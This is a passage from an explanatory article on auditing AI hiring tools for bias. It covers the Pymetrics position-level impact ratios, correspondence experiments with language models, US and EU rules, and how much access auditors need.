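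Researchers from Pymetrics had published impact ratios for all positions combined, and none fell below 0.8. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data. They then calculated each racial group's ratio separately for every position with at least 30 applicants who had reported belonging to that group.

| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | After correction |
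|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |

Some differences will appear by chance across 772 significance tests, and the correction is designed to keep such false alarms to about 5% of the positions it flags. After the correction, 82 positions still showed adverse impact against Black applicants.

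Those 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, 26% of all that Black applicants submitted. If the classifiers had recommended Black applicants as often as the most selected group, they would have recommended another 11,513 of these applications. That implies an average gap of about 29 percentage points in these positions, compared with 6 points in the pooled data. For Asian applicants, the affected positions received 15% of applications, and equal rates would have added 29,320 recommendations.

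Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary for general readers, gives the 26% as a share of Black applicants. The paper's figure for applicants is 31%; the two differ because people could apply to more than one position. The summary also states that the tools increase racial bias, which the data can't establish because it doesn't show whom the same employers would have chosen without them.

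Pooling positions can hide gaps that cancel each other out. Bana gave an example in Jackie Dunham's report on the study, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026). If a model selects too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, the average looks balanced. In the Pymetrics data, dilution probably mattered more than cancelling. Few positions had adverse impact against White applicants, so large gaps in the opposite direction were rare, but hundreds of positions with small gaps pulled the average towards equality.

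Grouping similar jobs together also hid most of the problem. Across computer and mathematical jobs, the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the limit, but 15 of the 48 positions in that category had adverse impact against them before correction.

Only 40% of applicants stated their race, so Bommasani and colleagues expect that they missed some affected positions. They also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, and their results may not apply to tools that read CVs. Fortune (2026) reported that Harver, which now owns Pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

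### Rejected everywhere

Impact ratios also can't show whether a tool keeps rejecting the same people. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If every application had an independent 41.8% chance of rejection, the figure would be about 3%. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate. For every number of applications, they found that more people than expected were rejected from all the positions they applied to.

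Part of the reason is that Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so different classifiers evaluated the same data. Some employers also shared a classifier. The rejected applicants may also have been weaker candidates, but the data can't show whether they were.

To find out whether these people had any chance elsewhere, the researchers asked Pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. They got results for 939 people, each recommended by at least 52 models. An applicant who applied more widely, but only to plausible positions, would need about 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. If the decisions were independent, 10 would be enough.

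The researchers did all of this without needing to examine a classifier's weights or know how the models worked. They found the racial gaps by adding one column, the position, to an ordinary output analysis. To find the complete rejections, they also had to recognise the same applicant in different places, and for the simulation they needed Pymetrics to run its models on request.

### Changing the name on an application

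In a correspondence experiment, researchers send out job applications that match except for signals of race or gender, which removes differences in qualifications. Economists have long used such paired-input tests on human recruiters. The largest such study that Bommasani and colleagues discuss sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies.

In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues adapted the method to language models, using real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. As far as they knew, the district didn't screen applicants with a language model, so the experiment tested what would happen if it did.

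Each of the 801 applicants had supplied a CV and a recorded interview, which the researchers transcribed. They gave a model both texts and a job description and asked for a hiring rating from 1 to 5. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, a 2024 preprint, first reports results for the unaltered applications. The impact ratios for GPT-3.5 depended on the rating required for hiring. If the district hired only applicants rated 5, it would choose Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. With a cut-off of 4, it would choose White applicants more often, and with a cut-off of 3 the rates were nearly equal. These estimates were imprecise, and the groups may have differed in experience.

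The researchers then made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. They changed names, titles and pronouns, and replaced the college with one chosen at random from three similar Texas universities. As a check, they asked the models to identify each applicant's race and gender. Most models gave the intended answer more than 90% of the time.

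The published study covers 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The models tended to rate women slightly above men, and Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants slightly above White ones. According to the study's supplement, these differences would change hiring rates by a few percentage points. With GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interviews, told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidelines or moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia. The researchers suspect that the companies overcorrected when they trained the models to avoid bias. Karvonen and Marks later found gaps in the same direction in their CV tests.

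Newer models have smaller gaps in some tests. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compares answers to pairs of CVs with White-sounding and Black-sounding names. Only pairs with different answers affect the gap:

gap = (b − c) / N

where b is the number of pairs in which only the White-named candidate got a callback, c is the number in which only the Black-named candidate did, and N is the number of all pairs. For GPT-3.5, b was 953 and c was 443, and the gap was 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. Models released since July 2024 had either no significant gap or one in favour of Black names. GPT-5.4-mini's was 0.14 points in favour of Black names, which could be chance.

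Names can change decisions often even when the gap is small. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, which would be about 15% if it was tested on as many pairs as the GPT-3.5 figures imply, about 24,000. Some of those differences may be random, since language models can give different answers to the same prompt. An auditor can measure this randomness by submitting some applications twice with the same name and counting how often the answer changes.

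GPT-3.5 favoured minority applicants for the teaching jobs but White names in the later test. The two studies used different applications and prompts, and possibly different versions of the model. An audit result therefore applies only to the version, task and prompt the auditor tested.

### When changing the name is not enough

A tool can pass a correspondence experiment by deleting names and pronouns before the application reaches its model. Proxies such as career breaks or dialect may remain in the text, just as proxies may remain when a lender deletes the column for sex.

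Gaebler and colleagues tried this kind of blinding on the Texas applications, and it barely changed GPT-3.5's impact ratios. A classifier they trained on numerical representations of the texts could still predict applicants' race and gender after the obvious clues were removed. Like a probe, this classifier shows that the information is available but doesn't show that the hiring model used it.

Correspondence experiments also require the auditor to know which signal to change. The Pymetrics classifiers received only game results, so there were no names to swap. If an auditor had submitted the same game results for an Asian and a White applicant, the scores would have been identical. Comparing selection rates was the better test for those classifiers, but only a correspondence experiment could isolate the effect of a name on the teaching applications.

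### What the law asks for

Bommasani and colleagues object to pooling across jobs because US employment law treats each job separately. A low impact ratio can prompt an investigation, but it doesn't prove that the employer broke the law. The employer can defend a procedure by showing that it relates to the job and meets a business need.

The four-fifths rule is losing its official status. In December 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, approved a final rule withdrawing the 1978 guidelines, as SHRM reported in *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). Employers can still be liable for adverse impact under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. The National Law Review notes that the EEOC did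 not intend the change to affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. Auditors can still calculate the ratio, but 0.8 will carry less authority as a pass mark.

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. The auditor must calculate impact ratios by race and gender, and the employer must publish them. Gaebler and colleagues explain that the law doesn't require anyone to act on a low ratio, and that employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. They cite a count of only 19 audits published in the first six months.

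An audit under Local Law 144 could also miss the gaps in the Pymetrics data. The law allows a vendor to give the auditor data from several employers, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's worked example appears to merge the data. A vendor could comply by reporting a pooled ratio of 0.90 while dozens of its positions had ratios below 0.8. The researchers recommend that auditors report every position separately.

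The European Union's AI Act classifies hiring tools as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems will have to examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to reduce them. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

None of these rules requires evidence from activations. The American rules concern selection rates, and the European duty concerns data. Checking the data could reveal the imbalances that researchers planted in face classifiers, but not how much a particular network relied on them.

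Courts may also add requirements. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a Black job seeker claims that Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. Dunham reports that the judge has ruled that Workday can count as an employer under federal law because it does screening that its clients would otherwise do. The ruling gives vendors a reason to keep better evidence about their models.

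### How much access auditors need

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than a system's outputs. With white-box access, an auditor can also fine-tune the model and read its weights, activations and gradients. They add a third category, outside-the-box access, which covers the training data, code, documentation and results of the company's own tests.

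White-box access would let an auditor use gradients to search for unfair decisions, as ADF does, instead of trying inputs at random. The auditor could also test what happens after a customer modifies the model, which the mortgage study raised as a risk. Tripathy and Buckmann recommend testing both outputs and internals.

The Pymetrics study shows where outside-the-box access would have helped most. Once an audit finds adverse impact, the next legal question may be whether another procedure would serve the employer equally well with a smaller gap. Bommasani and colleagues could not answer it because they did not know which alternative models Pymetrics had considered or could have built. They also could not tell whether the gaps came from the games, the employees clients chose as examples, or something else.

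However, evidence from inside a company can be too reassuring. In an earlier study funded by Pymetrics, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. The later data still contained 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants. Other models may have been responsible, but a constraint can also fail if the real applicants differ from the people in the training data.

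*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least black-box access. Auditors can use the same tests on any kind of model, repeat them easily and try inputs that no customer has submitted. The paper also argues that the results are sure to match the system's behaviour in practice, which is true only if the auditor tests the version, settings and kinds of input that customers use. Even the anti-bias repairs for CV screening would need testing under these conditions, because a recruiter's prompt can change the gap between groups.

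Vendors have reason to refuse deeper access, since weights and training data are trade secrets and a leaked model is hard to recover. Casper and colleagues propose safeguards to limit that risk. Bommasani and colleagues did not examine weights but still had to sign non-disclosure agreements, and their access ended in December 2025.

Internal audits also take more work. Impact ratios for 1,746 positions can be calculated in a spreadsheet, but looking for race-related directions in several hundred models would require suitable test data and checks for each model. Even after an internal audit, nobody could say what result should count as a pass. A limit on how accurately a probe can predict race would make little sense in radiology, where Glocker and colleagues could predict race from a network that had not been trained on X-rays. A limit on the size of activations would depend on their arbitrary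 scale.

The strongest reason to begin with outputs is that decisions harm people. A Black applicant rejected by a Pymetrics model lost a chance at a job whether or not anyone could find race represented in the model's weights. An auditor with limited time should therefore first compare selection rates between groups for each position, then ask for internal access when a gap needs an explanation or the developer proposes a repair.
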